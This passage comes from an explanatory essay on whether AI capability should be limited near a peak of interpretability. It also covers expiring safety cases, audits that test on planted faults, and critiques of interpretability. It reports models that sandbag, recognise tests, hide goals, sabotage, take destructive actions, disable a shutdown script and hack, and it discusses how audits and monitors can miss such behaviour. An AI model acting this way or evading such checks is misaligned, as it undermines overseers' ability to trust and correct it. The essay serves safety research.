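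In Plan A, interpretability comes after control. Kokotajlo expects developers to find that their guarded models are somewhat misaligned, perhaps dishonest at times because of how they were trained. Researchers then change the training, see how the models change, and use interpretability to see more clearly what the models are thinking. Because nobody is racing, they can also redesign the models from scratch to be easier to interpret, or make them rely more on reasoning written in words. He thinks a couple of years of this, with huge investment, could produce AIs that are honest in a way people understand fairly well. Probes would show no secret plotting, and textbooks would explain how training gave a model its concept of honesty and led the model to act on that concept.

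He calls this result non-robust because nobody could prove that the model would stay honest outside its tests, or that AIs it built would be honest. It would still be good enough to let enormous numbers of the models do alignment research at perhaps 100 times human speed. They would look for a more robust solution, such as systems that are transparent from the ground up or whose behaviour people can prove things about. The countries move on only when they have solved the relevant problems. Kokotajlo says they can keep extending the pause if they haven't. Alexander sets a higher bar for superintelligence than for giving the existing AIs more authority, and would accept a wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs said they needed it.

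Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors put the chance of governments adopting Plan A, or something like it, at between about 5% and 20%. Even if governments do adopt it, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He thinks alignment is probably solvable if the plan is carried out really well, but overall he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

One objection is that research done during the pause could lead people to the wrong conclusions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he expects people who use AIs to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern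 methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it. Good interpretability would help by letting researchers check the AIs' advice against what they found inside the models. If they understood little of the models, they would have to take much more of the advice on trust.

None of this depends on interpretability peaking. Kokotajlo hopes the models will have concepts such as honesty and cheating that are "maybe very similar to human concepts". These resemble Olah's crisp abstractions, but Kokotajlo doesn't argue that stronger models would lose them. If Olah's curve is right and the peak is near the level of top experts, Plan A would stop at a good level for interpretability, though its reasons for stopping there are different.

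A long pause would help interpretability even if there were no peak, because models would change more slowly. Suppose 70% of findings about one generation of models still apply to the next. If a new generation arrives every year, about 3% of the first year's findings still apply after ten years, whereas all of them still apply if the same models stay in use. Plan A would lose some of this benefit whenever researchers redesigned the models, but they would do so to make the models easier to understand, which is seldom why competing developers replace a model. This is a better argument for a pause than the peak is, because it assumes nothing about the curve's shape, but it doesn't favour pausing at any particular capability level.

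### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would stop earlier. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at thinking). A system that matched or exceeded the best people in all three could replace people wholesale, and he wants nobody to build one. Systems with one or two of the properties, which he calls Tool AI, would remain legal, and he thinks they could bring most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

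Aguirre would enforce this with hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, backed by law and by security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of weaker or narrower systems would have some protection from this liability. The most capable systems would also need guarantees of safety and controllability before both development and deployment. The proposal therefore limits the training, release and operation of models, with release the least important of the three.

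His main reasons are that superhuman AI would escape human control, concentrate power and set off conflict between states. He also compares reading a network's weights to discerning thoughts by looking inside a brain, and asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. But he considers current models already largely unexplainable, and doesn't suggest that they become easier to explain as they approach human level. He thinks many of the risks would remain even if researchers completely solved alignment. Better interpretability would therefore weaken only part of his case, although he allows that humanity might choose to build stronger systems once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely.

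Aguirre's limit and a limit at the peak would permit different systems. Aguirre does not object to a program that plays Go far better than any person, because it is narrow, but Olah suspected that such a program contains abstractions no human player has. A general agent as able as the best human experts might be near the peak and comparatively easy to interpret, but it has all three properties that Aguirre does not want combined in one system. Plan A would keep billions of such agents in use during its pause.

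### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A limit on the strength of a single model doesn't have to reduce what people can do with it by the same amount. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they often do better when they write more. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested how well a monitor could detect properties of a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour, by reading that reasoning. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer could match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's behaviour was easier to monitor, but it used more computation overall.

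The extra cost depends on the two models. For example, if the smaller one costs a quarter as much per word but has to write ten times as many, each answer costs two and a half times as much. Customers would also wait longer for an answer. A company might accept the extra cost and delay for an agent with access to its servers but not for a chatbot.

Kokotajlo gives a larger figure, also hypothetical, for a related choice. Models might reason more efficiently by passing along internal numbers instead of words, a method known as neuralese. If this were five times as efficient, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning would give up that fivefold gain. He offers this as an example of what a slowdown could allow developers to give up.

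In the trade measured at OpenAI, a smaller model that reasons at length matches a larger one that reasons only briefly. The smaller model won't necessarily keep up when the larger one also reasons at length. The result also concerns reasoning in words, so it doesn't show that the smaller model's internal concepts are any clearer. But it does illustrate the main trade-off of a capability limit, which is that over some range, people can get a system they can follow more easily by spending more money and time, without giving up performance.

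### One model on both sides of the peak

So far "near the peak" has meant a single level, but models are much better at some things than at others. Suppose the peak is at the level of the best human experts, scored as 100, and a model scores 150 in mathematics, 130 in programming, 70 in long-term planning and 50 in judging what people want. Its average is 100, but each skill is at least 30 points from the peak. If Olah's account applies to each skill separately, the model has alien abstractions for mathematics and confused ones for judging what people want, and an inspector would not find crisp human concepts in either area.

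A regulator could apply the limit to a model's strongest skill. A model could then be illegal because of its mathematics alone, and a legal one might be too weak at everything else to be useful. Applying the limit to the weakest skill would allow a system whose planning had just reached expert level but whose mathematics was far beyond anyone's. Plan A comes close to this second rule, since it waits for AI to match top experts at basically every profession. Kokotajlo describes the result as "exactly as good" as those experts, but a real system would probably surpass them in some skills long before it matched them in the last few. A pause that started then could come well after the peak in many fields.

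A more promising rule would limit only the skills that make a model dangerous, such as planning, deception and hacking. Inspectors worried about loss of control mainly need to know what a model is trying to achieve and whether it is hiding anything, and may not need to follow how it proves a theorem. If its planning and its understanding of people stayed near the level where they were easiest to interpret, its mathematical ability could rise much higher. Aguirre's proposal similarly allows great ability in one dimension as long as the others stay low.

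Limiting capability by skill is difficult because a network's skills aren't separate. A concept learned for mathematics may also be useful for planning, and inspectors who had skipped it would then miss part of a plan. Developers also can't easily improve one skill while holding another fixed, since the same general training tends to improve both. A limit by skill would need tests for each skill and a way to check that the readable parts of the model are the ones that control its behaviour.

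### If danger comes before the peak

A limit at the peak is most useful if the peak is close to the capability level at which an undetected fault could lead to a catastrophe. Olah's curve doesn't link the two levels, so either could come first. There might also be no peak.

| Where danger begins | Models at the limit | What a limit at the peak is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the peak | Easy to read and not yet dangerous | Some time to prepare. A higher limit, just below the danger level, would give up fewer benefits. |
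| At about the peak | Newly dangerous and as readable as models get | The most, if inspection is good enough to rely on. |
| Below the peak | As readable as models get, but already dangerous for some time | It prevents still stronger models, but gives no protection on the way up. |
| There is no peak because models only get harder to read | No special level to stop at | A limit helps interpretability at any level, and a lower one helps more. |
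| There is no peak because models keep getting easier to read | Less readable than stronger models would be | Interpretability gives no reason to stop. Any case for the limit rests on danger alone. |

If models become dangerous only well above the peak, researchers might even do better to let capability go somewhat past it. They could practise on alien abstractions while mistakes would still do little harm, and would understand those abstractions better by the time models became dangerous.

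If danger begins below the peak, developers have two unattractive choices. They can stop before the danger level, where models can't do much harm but still contain many confused abstractions, or they can continue towards the peak and rely on other safeguards until models become readable enough to inspect. Plan A in effect takes the second option, with control as the safeguard, although it doesn't describe this in terms of a peak. Kokotajlo and MIRI disagree largely about whether that can work. According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect things to go wrong before there are honest AIs at the level of top experts, because decision-makers will approve designs that only seem aligned. If they are right, a limit at that level would come too late, which is one reason some people call for a halt at a much lower level.

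Different dangers also begin at different levels of capability. The attack on Hugging Face shows that models could already cause serious harm through hacking in mid-2026, several years before Plan A's pause is due to begin. Kokotajlo thought the agents in that case were pursuing a short-term goal, a high score on a test, and he expects much worse from later systems that run companies or fight wars. If the peak is at about human level, it could come after the danger from hacking begins but before the danger of losing control altogether. A developer would then need a lower limit on hacking ability, or strong safeguards against hacking, long before a general limit near the peak took effect.

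## The case for safety arguments that expire

If nobody limits capability, developers will keep replacing their models, and evidence that one model is safe may not apply to the next. The third proposal would therefore attach an expiry condition to any safety case that relies on interpretability. Safety researchers have recommended such conditions since at least 2024, for reasons unrelated to a peak. If interpretability does peak, renewal could also become harder each time and eventually fail.

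### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the case Google DeepMind made in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a good enough understanding of its own situation to do this. The evidence is a set of tests which, according to DeepMind, show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

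A safety case can fail between its tests and its conclusion even when the tests are sound. The outside reviewers pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Causing that took access to a system that many others depended on but no stealth, and an AI with similar access might not need stealth to cause similar damage.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of safety argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe. They expected developers to move through these in roughly that order as models become more powerful. Interpretability matters most for the third kind, because once a model is clearly able to do serious harm,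 the developer has to show something about what the model is trying to do.

The claim is then that the model has no dangerous hidden goal, and the evidence is that auditors looked for one and found nothing. The argument linking the two is that the auditors would have found such a goal if it existed. Interpretability can support this argument by letting auditors look for goals that don't show in the model's behaviour.

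The value of a clean audit depends on how many hidden goals the audit would miss. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 95% of such goals, a model that passes has about a 0.55% chance of having one. The chance rises to 1.6% if the audit finds 85% of them and to 5.3% if it finds half. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. If every hidden goal led to a catastrophe, an audit would have to find more than 99% of them to meet that standard without other safeguards.

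### Internal evidence in recent risk reports

In 2025 Amodei thought that formal tests of a model's internals would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. In the company's reports so far, these tests have a smaller role.

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first complete case about misaligned models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a future obligation under its own safety policy. Before that it had published only sketches of possible arguments, one of which relied on interpretability. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were estimating the existing level of risk, not arguing that it was below a level fixed in advance. Without a fixed standard, nobody can say when a model has stopped meeting it and the case has expired.

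The next such report, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, appeared in February 2026. In it the company acknowledges that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying a model in isolation. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught a misaligned goal that was active across a wide range of situations, but did not think it likely to catch one that appeared only in situations the researchers hadn't studied. The investigation is therefore evidence that Opus 4.6 isn't plotting all the time, but hardly any evidence that it lacks a rarely triggered misaligned goal, such as one from a backdoor that someone planted in its training data.

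Anthropic also uses interpretability to make its behavioural tests more trustworthy. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers ran most of the important tests both with and without suppressing the internal activity that represents being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the stronger model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The company had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose misbehaviour that a model would show only in real use. If the method stopped working on later models, the behavioural tests would become less trustworthy, so outdated interpretability evidence could weaken parts of a safety case that appear to concern only behaviour.

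Interpretability can also help explain a fault that people have already noticed. In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, its published report on the new model's tests, said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it knew these actions were transgressive when it took them. That finding is useful for deciding how to retrain the model, but it doesn't show that the model has no other faults.

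METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's first two sabotage reports with access to unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. Its main objection was that the model could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests might not make obvious.

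The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), again agreed with the overall conclusion. But METR's verdict was "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the audit. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the audit had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not yet have that evidence.

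*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published the same month as Anthropic's second report, describes a similar gap across the field. It notes that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but that computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI.

An expiry condition on interpretability evidence would rarely invalidate a whole safety case today, because the evidence supports only part of it. The condition would matter far more if developers came to rely on tests of models' internals, as Amodei expected.

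### Testing the audit on planted faults

In the 2025 auditing exercise that Amodei described, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the separate program that rates answers during training. If the reward model mistakenly gave long answers higher scores, for example, a model with this objective would pad its answers even when users wanted short ones.

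*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified this objective by using sparse autoencoders, among other techniques, and inspecting which features were active. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, the model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the investigators found both the concerning behaviour and its cause. This was the only one of the company's major exercises in which researchers worked hard to make the fault difficult to find.

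Anthropic describes three later exercises in the same report. In the first, an automated audit found the odd behaviour in seven of ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that had been instructed to misbehave. One of the three it missed did research badly on purpose, which an auditor could mistake for lack of skill. In the second, the automated audit rated all four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than the normal versions. In the third, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, without flagging either of the two harmless ones.

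These are good results, but the samples are small. Using the usual 95% confidence interval, an audit that finds four faults out of four could still have a true success rate of only 40%. For seven out of ten, the lower bound is 35%.

The results also apply only to models like the ones tested. Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which it considered the most likely to evade detection. Auditors who can find a goal in Haiku 3.5 could miss the same goal in a stronger model, which may represent it through different concepts or conceal it better.

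Models of the same capability can also differ a great deal. Szablewski and colleagues took two small open models, each with about a billion parameters, and trained versions of them to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They instilled each quirk with up to seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with four interpretability methods, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

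Success at finding the quirks varied widely with the quirk, the base model and the training method, and few patterns held throughout. Researchers usually make test models by adding quirks after the original training, but quirks blended into a stage of that training were often harder to find. Quirks that a model acquired by training on another model's answers were generally much harder to find.

Faults in real models probably arise during ordinary training, so a success rate measured on faults added afterwards may be too high. Results from models this small may not carry over to large ones. But they suggest that a peak in audit scores could be hard to identify, because a fall from one generation of models to the next could be due to a change in how researchers planted the faults.

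### How a safety case goes stale

Safety arguments most often expire because the developer changes the model. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, nearly every newly fine-tuned model needs at least a partial new audit, because a small amount of extra training can change how a model behaves. The report exempts patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation, if there is good reason to expect no important change.

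People can disagree about how much a model must change before its predecessor's record becomes weaker evidence of its safety. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to count in its favour. METR, which had seen private information about the differences in scale and training, thought those differences were too large for the record to give strong assurance. Two months later, Anthropic gave this kind of argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the gain in capability was larger than the gains between earlier releases.

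A model's concepts may also change in ways that the tools can't detect. Suppose auditors look for a feature that represents deception, because earlier models had one that closely matched the human idea. A stronger model might plan with a concept that covers some kinds of deception, some kinds of negotiation and something people have no word for. The old feature would stay inactive while the model planned to mislead someone, and the audit would find no deception. This is the only cause of staleness that depends on the final decline in Olah's curve, and the tool's output might not reveal it. Training can also make a model pass the tools' checks without removing the fault that auditors are looking for.

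Other parts of a safety case can become outdated even if the model stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification, because people find new ways around safeguards and new ways to cause harm.

Some of the evidence is already old when it is published. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for its pilot report on 20 August and finished it on 26 October. Its August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long.

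### An expiry rule with numbers

Suppose a developer plants faults in 40 test models and its auditors find 38 of them, or 95%. The safety case requires a detection rate of at least 85%. The developer expects from experience that the rate will fall by 5 percentage points with each new generation of models unless it improves its tools. These figures are invented.

On the measured rate alone, the case lasts two generations. The expected rate is 90% after one and 85% after two, and after three it is below the standard. But 40 tests can't measure the rate exactly, and a cautious developer would use the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. A common approximation is

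0.95 − 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 40) ≈ 0.88

By this estimate the current model passes at 88%, but the next one would be at about 83%, so the case has to expire before the next generation comes into use.

Even that is too generous, because the approximation works badly when the rate is close to 100% and there are few tests. An exact calculation puts the lower bound at about 83%, so the case would not have met the standard in the first place. The next table shows how more tests would raise the lower bound at the same measured rate of 95%.

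| Planted faults found | Exact lower bound now | One generation later | Two generations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| 95 of 100 | 89% | 84% | 79% |
| 190 of 200 | 91% | 86% | 81% |

With 100 tests, the safety case is valid only for the current model, and with 200 it lasts one more generation. No number of tests could make it last two more generations, because that would require a lower bound of 95%, and the lower bound always stays a little below the measured rate.

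The assumption of a steady loss is also doubtful near a peak. Suppose the measured detection rate starts at 95%, then falls by 2 points in the first generation past the peak, by 5 in the second and by 12 in the third. After the first fall, a developer that assumed a 2-point loss each generation would expect the rate to stay at or above 85% through the fifth generation, but it would drop to 76% in the third. Before the peak, the same rule could end a safety case too early, while the audit was getting better. A developer can use past losses to plan its next test but shouldn't skip the test because of them.

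### Expiry by date, capability or failed test

The simplest expiry condition is a date, because everyone can see when it has passed and the developer doesn't have to measure anything. Clymer and colleagues proposed that each safety case should cover a fixed period of use, and that regulators should reassess the system before extending it, as they do when nuclear operators renew a licence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly dates its findings, assessing the risk from AI agents inside four large developers between 16 February and 16 March.

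The weakness of an expiry date is that models don't change on a schedule. A one-year limit would have been far too long in early 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview less than two months after its report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined another of Anthropic's February reports, noted that the report did not apply to Mythos Preview. For an unchanged model, an expiry date may be too strict, and could push a developer to replace an old, well-studied model with a new one that auditors understand less well.

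A developer could instead let a case expire when capability rises by a set amount. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 lists many events that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including several capability gains. One is an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Another is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task while seeming to do only its main job. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning.

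This ties expiry to capability, the horizontal axis of Olah's curve, but it works only if developers can measure capability well. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after a follow-up. A capability threshold could also miss a new kind of model that scores no higher but works differently inside. Anthropic's list separately covers one such case, a model that does much more of its reasoning outside text people can read.

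The third possibility is to plant faults in each new generation of models, retest the audit on them, and end the safety case if the detection rate falls below the standard. This directly checks the step in the argument that is most likely to fail. Anthropic's list includes something close to it, a study showing that a model could get past every audit method and still do serious harm. But the list doesn't require anyone to do that study before the company widely deploys a new model.

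Retesting takes time, and it measures only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Developers may also tune the audit until it passes. METR recommends reserving some audit methods that developers never use to improve a model, so that those methods remain a fair check. For the same reason, outsiders could choose the faults. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest planting the faults with several training methods, including those that make them hardest to find.

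The three conditions can work together. A rise in capability or a change in design would require a new test, a date would require one if neither had happened for a while, and only the test result would determine whether the case still held. A safety case that developers update as conditions change is often called a dynamic safety case. Some current commitments are too vague to require such updates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses one company's policy that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and calls for more detail about what would make an update necessary.

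The reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted it to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They thought this was especially necessary because the case relied on the absence of certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was actively working to improve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that writing on safety cases for AI alignment has neglected how to maintain them over a system's whole life. Engineers in older industries call the result "safety case shelf-ware".

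### When nobody can renew the case

One objection to expiry conditions is that a safety case already applies to only one model. If developers audit every new model from scratch, the old case stops mattering when they retire the old model, so an expiry condition adds little except paperwork.

The case for expiring safety arguments mostly holds while models are becoming easier to understand. Each renewal repeats familiar work, perhaps with better tools and a model whose concepts are clearer. After interpretability peaks, meeting the same standard would take more effort each time. Suppose the audit takes 10 person-months for the first model past the peak, and twice as much for each one after it. If the developer can devote at most 50 person-months to an audit before each release, it can audit the first three models, which take 10, 20 and 40 person-months, but not the fourth, which would take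 80. Unless AI auditors can take over some of the work, the developer would have to release the fourth model without a valid safety case or not release it.

Real safety cases already take a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's pilot took six months and required information from hundreds of people. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, although the reviewers had little contact with the company. Later reports have come out much faster than the pilot, so practice is evidently making the work easier at present. We can't infer much from this about how much work interpretability would take past a peak, since most of the evidence in those reports concerns the models' behaviour.

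If interpretability may peak, developers have more reason to decide beforehand what happens if a safety case can't be renewed. A developer could keep using the last model with a valid case. Or it could use the new model with fewer permissions and closer monitoring, and argue that these controls would stop the model from causing harm, rather than that the model is trustworthy. That argument would need its own evidence, and the controls would have to work even if the model had the hidden goal that auditors could no longer rule out.

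The developer should also commit to the standard before it sees the result. If a new model scores 78% against a requirement of 85%, and a competitor has just released something better, the company will be tempted to decide that 75% was enough. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors monitor safety cases continuously and revoke a certification when new evidence invalidates it. Auditors would need a clear test to enforce, and in 2025 Amodei argued that governments should not yet require tests of models' internals, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. Anthropic's list gives the events after which its conclusions would no longer clearly apply, but it does not commit the company to withdrawing a model when one of those events occurs.

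Going back to an older model also takes preparation. By the time a renewal fails, the developer may have moved its customers and much of its own programming to the new model. To switch back, it would need to have kept the old model running, with enough computing capacity to handle that work again.

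## The case against planning around a peak

Planning around a peak makes sense only if models past the peak become harder to understand for everyone who might inspect them, people understand models at the peak well enough to rely on what they find, and models reach the peak before they become seriously dangerous. Each assumption has critics, but only Hubinger's doubt is about Olah's curve itself. Neel Nanda and the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubt that interpretability can guarantee safety at any level of capability. People who want an immediate halt to AI development argue from the danger of stronger systems and say little about interpretability.

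### A reader with AI assistants

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger calls the curve's final decline an artefact of relying on a human overseer to inspect the model. He thinks interpretability could plausibly keep rising, or at least level off somewhere high, with an "amplified overseer", a person who gives parts of each question to AI assistants. The assistants improve as models do, so the overseer becomes more capable too.

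Suppose a model that plans shipping routes relies on a single concept that mixes weather, fuel prices and the habits of port officials. A person studying examples of when the concept activates might give up after a week. AI assistants could sort 100,000 examples into groups, propose a definition for each group, and predict when the concept will activate next, so that the person only has to check the predictions. The model could be well past the peak of interpretability for an unaided person but not for a person with these assistants.

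The same post describes two techniques that would help such an overseer. The first is model diffing, which compares versions of a model and describes the differences as changes in its concepts. An overseer who understood the previous version would then have to study only the changes. The second is rewarding a model during training for being easy to inspect. A model's readability would then depend partly on its training, so the peak might not stay at any fixed level of capability. The post acknowledges the danger that the model learns to look transparent without being so.

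Hubinger made the remark in passing and drew no policy from it. Someone who accepted it would work on the assistants and on ways to check them. They would worry less about finishing other interpretability research by a certain date, because better assistants could do much of it later with less effort. Limiting capability at the human peak would give up the benefits of stronger models without improving understanding. Safety cases would still need an expiry condition, but it would depend on the gap between the model and the assistants inspecting it. A case might lapse, for example, when a developer replaced the model but not the assistants.

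People who plan around a peak can reply that the assistants are models too, and someone has to know that they report honestly. People can check the first assistant by reading it themselves, which works best if it is a model at the peak. After that, each assistant has to check the next. If, for illustration, each one has a 95% chance of being reliable provided the one before it was, then a chain of six has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of being reliable throughout. At 99% per assistant, the chance is about 94%. Every later check depends on the first assistant, so developers would have good reason to stay near the peak until they had built and checked it.

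This reply supports only a temporary stop near the peak, not a permanent limit. How long the stop should last depends on how well automated interpretability works in practice.

### A peak too low to rely on

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda says interpretability has problems as serious as those of judging an AI by its behaviour. He used to believe that people need interpretability to know whether they can trust an AI, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find its internal processes much harder to fake. He agrees that behaviour is weak evidence, but he thinks people who make this argument overlook the problems with interpretability.

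Nanda tentatively suggests that a highly reliable method would have about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect current approaches, whether they study a model's internals or its behaviour, to be that reliable for superintelligence. One difficulty is ruling out deception, and he asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to do so. If they understand only half of a model when interpretability peaks, that is far too little to rule out deception, regardless of how much their understanding declines afterwards.

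To get around the problem, a commenter under the post suggested that if people understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part and leave out whatever is hidden in the rest. This would turn Goh's test of faithfulness, in which a readable version replaces the original network, into a safeguard. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of the part of a model it covered, and even that part was tiny. Nanda replied that a reconstruction can carry over things nobody has understood, such as the exact strength of each feature, or a feature whose meaning differs slightly from its label. He added that many rules that make sense individually might combine into something unexpected. He thought the idea could help if researchers solved these problems, but his main doubt was whether they could.

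Two years earlier, Segerie (2023) had made a harsher case in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that auditing a model for deception was out of reach. He cited Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer some means of combating deception, and judged that the field had reached level two. Auditing exercises from 2025 onward have made some of this pessimism out of date.

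Another of Segerie's points, taken from Hubinger, still applies. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not contain any plan to do so, just as a robot that cleans a factory needs no plan for finding itself in a jungle. It might still seize power if the chance came. Auditors could therefore read every concept in the model correctly and find no plot, because none existed yet. They would have to predict what the model would do in circumstances new to both it and them, which is harder than reading what it is thinking now.

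Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a big convert to probes, which are simple detectors for particular patterns in a model's internal activity, and he wants a portfolio of methods. By the summary of Wiblin, who hosted the interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives examples of what remains. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood only a little of the model's internals, but enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

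In another case, Nanda, Smith and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read its chain of thought and found that it was confused by being told both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

If interpretability is only one of several safeguards, its decline may matter little. Suppose, to use made-up rates, that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 90% of a model's sabotage attempts, and a probe catches half of those the monitor misses. Together they miss 5%. If the probe's rate falls from 50% to 30% after the peak, they miss 7%. If the probe's rate stays at 50% but the monitor's falls from 90% to 60%, they miss 20%. A developer in this position should worry more about the monitor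 getting worse than about the peak.

On this view, the timing of research should depend on which behaviours models display and which problems researchers can test their methods on. Nanda, Smith and colleagues recommend waiting to study some questions until models are capable enough to be good subjects. They want most work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value work that could help within two to five. Any capability limit should be set where the safeguards as a whole stop being adequate, which could be before or after the peak. Safety cases should expire when the combined protection falls below the standard, so a weaker probe needn't end a case if the developer has improved another safeguard enough to compensate.

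A fall in the probe's rate matters more if the monitor fails badly. Developers train commercial models to sound friendly, and one commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that this could make a model's words a less faithful guide to its thinking than its internals. Models may also come to reason in a form that nobody can read. If the monitor catches only 20% of attempts, the same fall in the probe's rate raises the share that gets through from 40% to 56%. Someone who plans around a peak could therefore accept Nanda's view of layered defences and still expect interpretability to matter most in the models where it has begun to decline.

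A different reply is that estimates based on current methods could be far too low. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. A long period of study near the peak might produce such a breakthrough. That possibility is a reason to fund ambitious research, but it does little to justify relying on interpretability in a safety case before the breakthrough happens.

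### Halting now

In Dario Amodei's November essay, Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge, and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or prevent that, whether or not its competitors do the same.

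Häggström's comparison suggests an objection to waiting for a peak, though he doesn't mention peaks or interpretability. A driver who plans to stop at a landmark has to keep driving through the fog until he sees it, and the landmark might be beyond the edge.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI set out what stopping would involve. They draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would rule out new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

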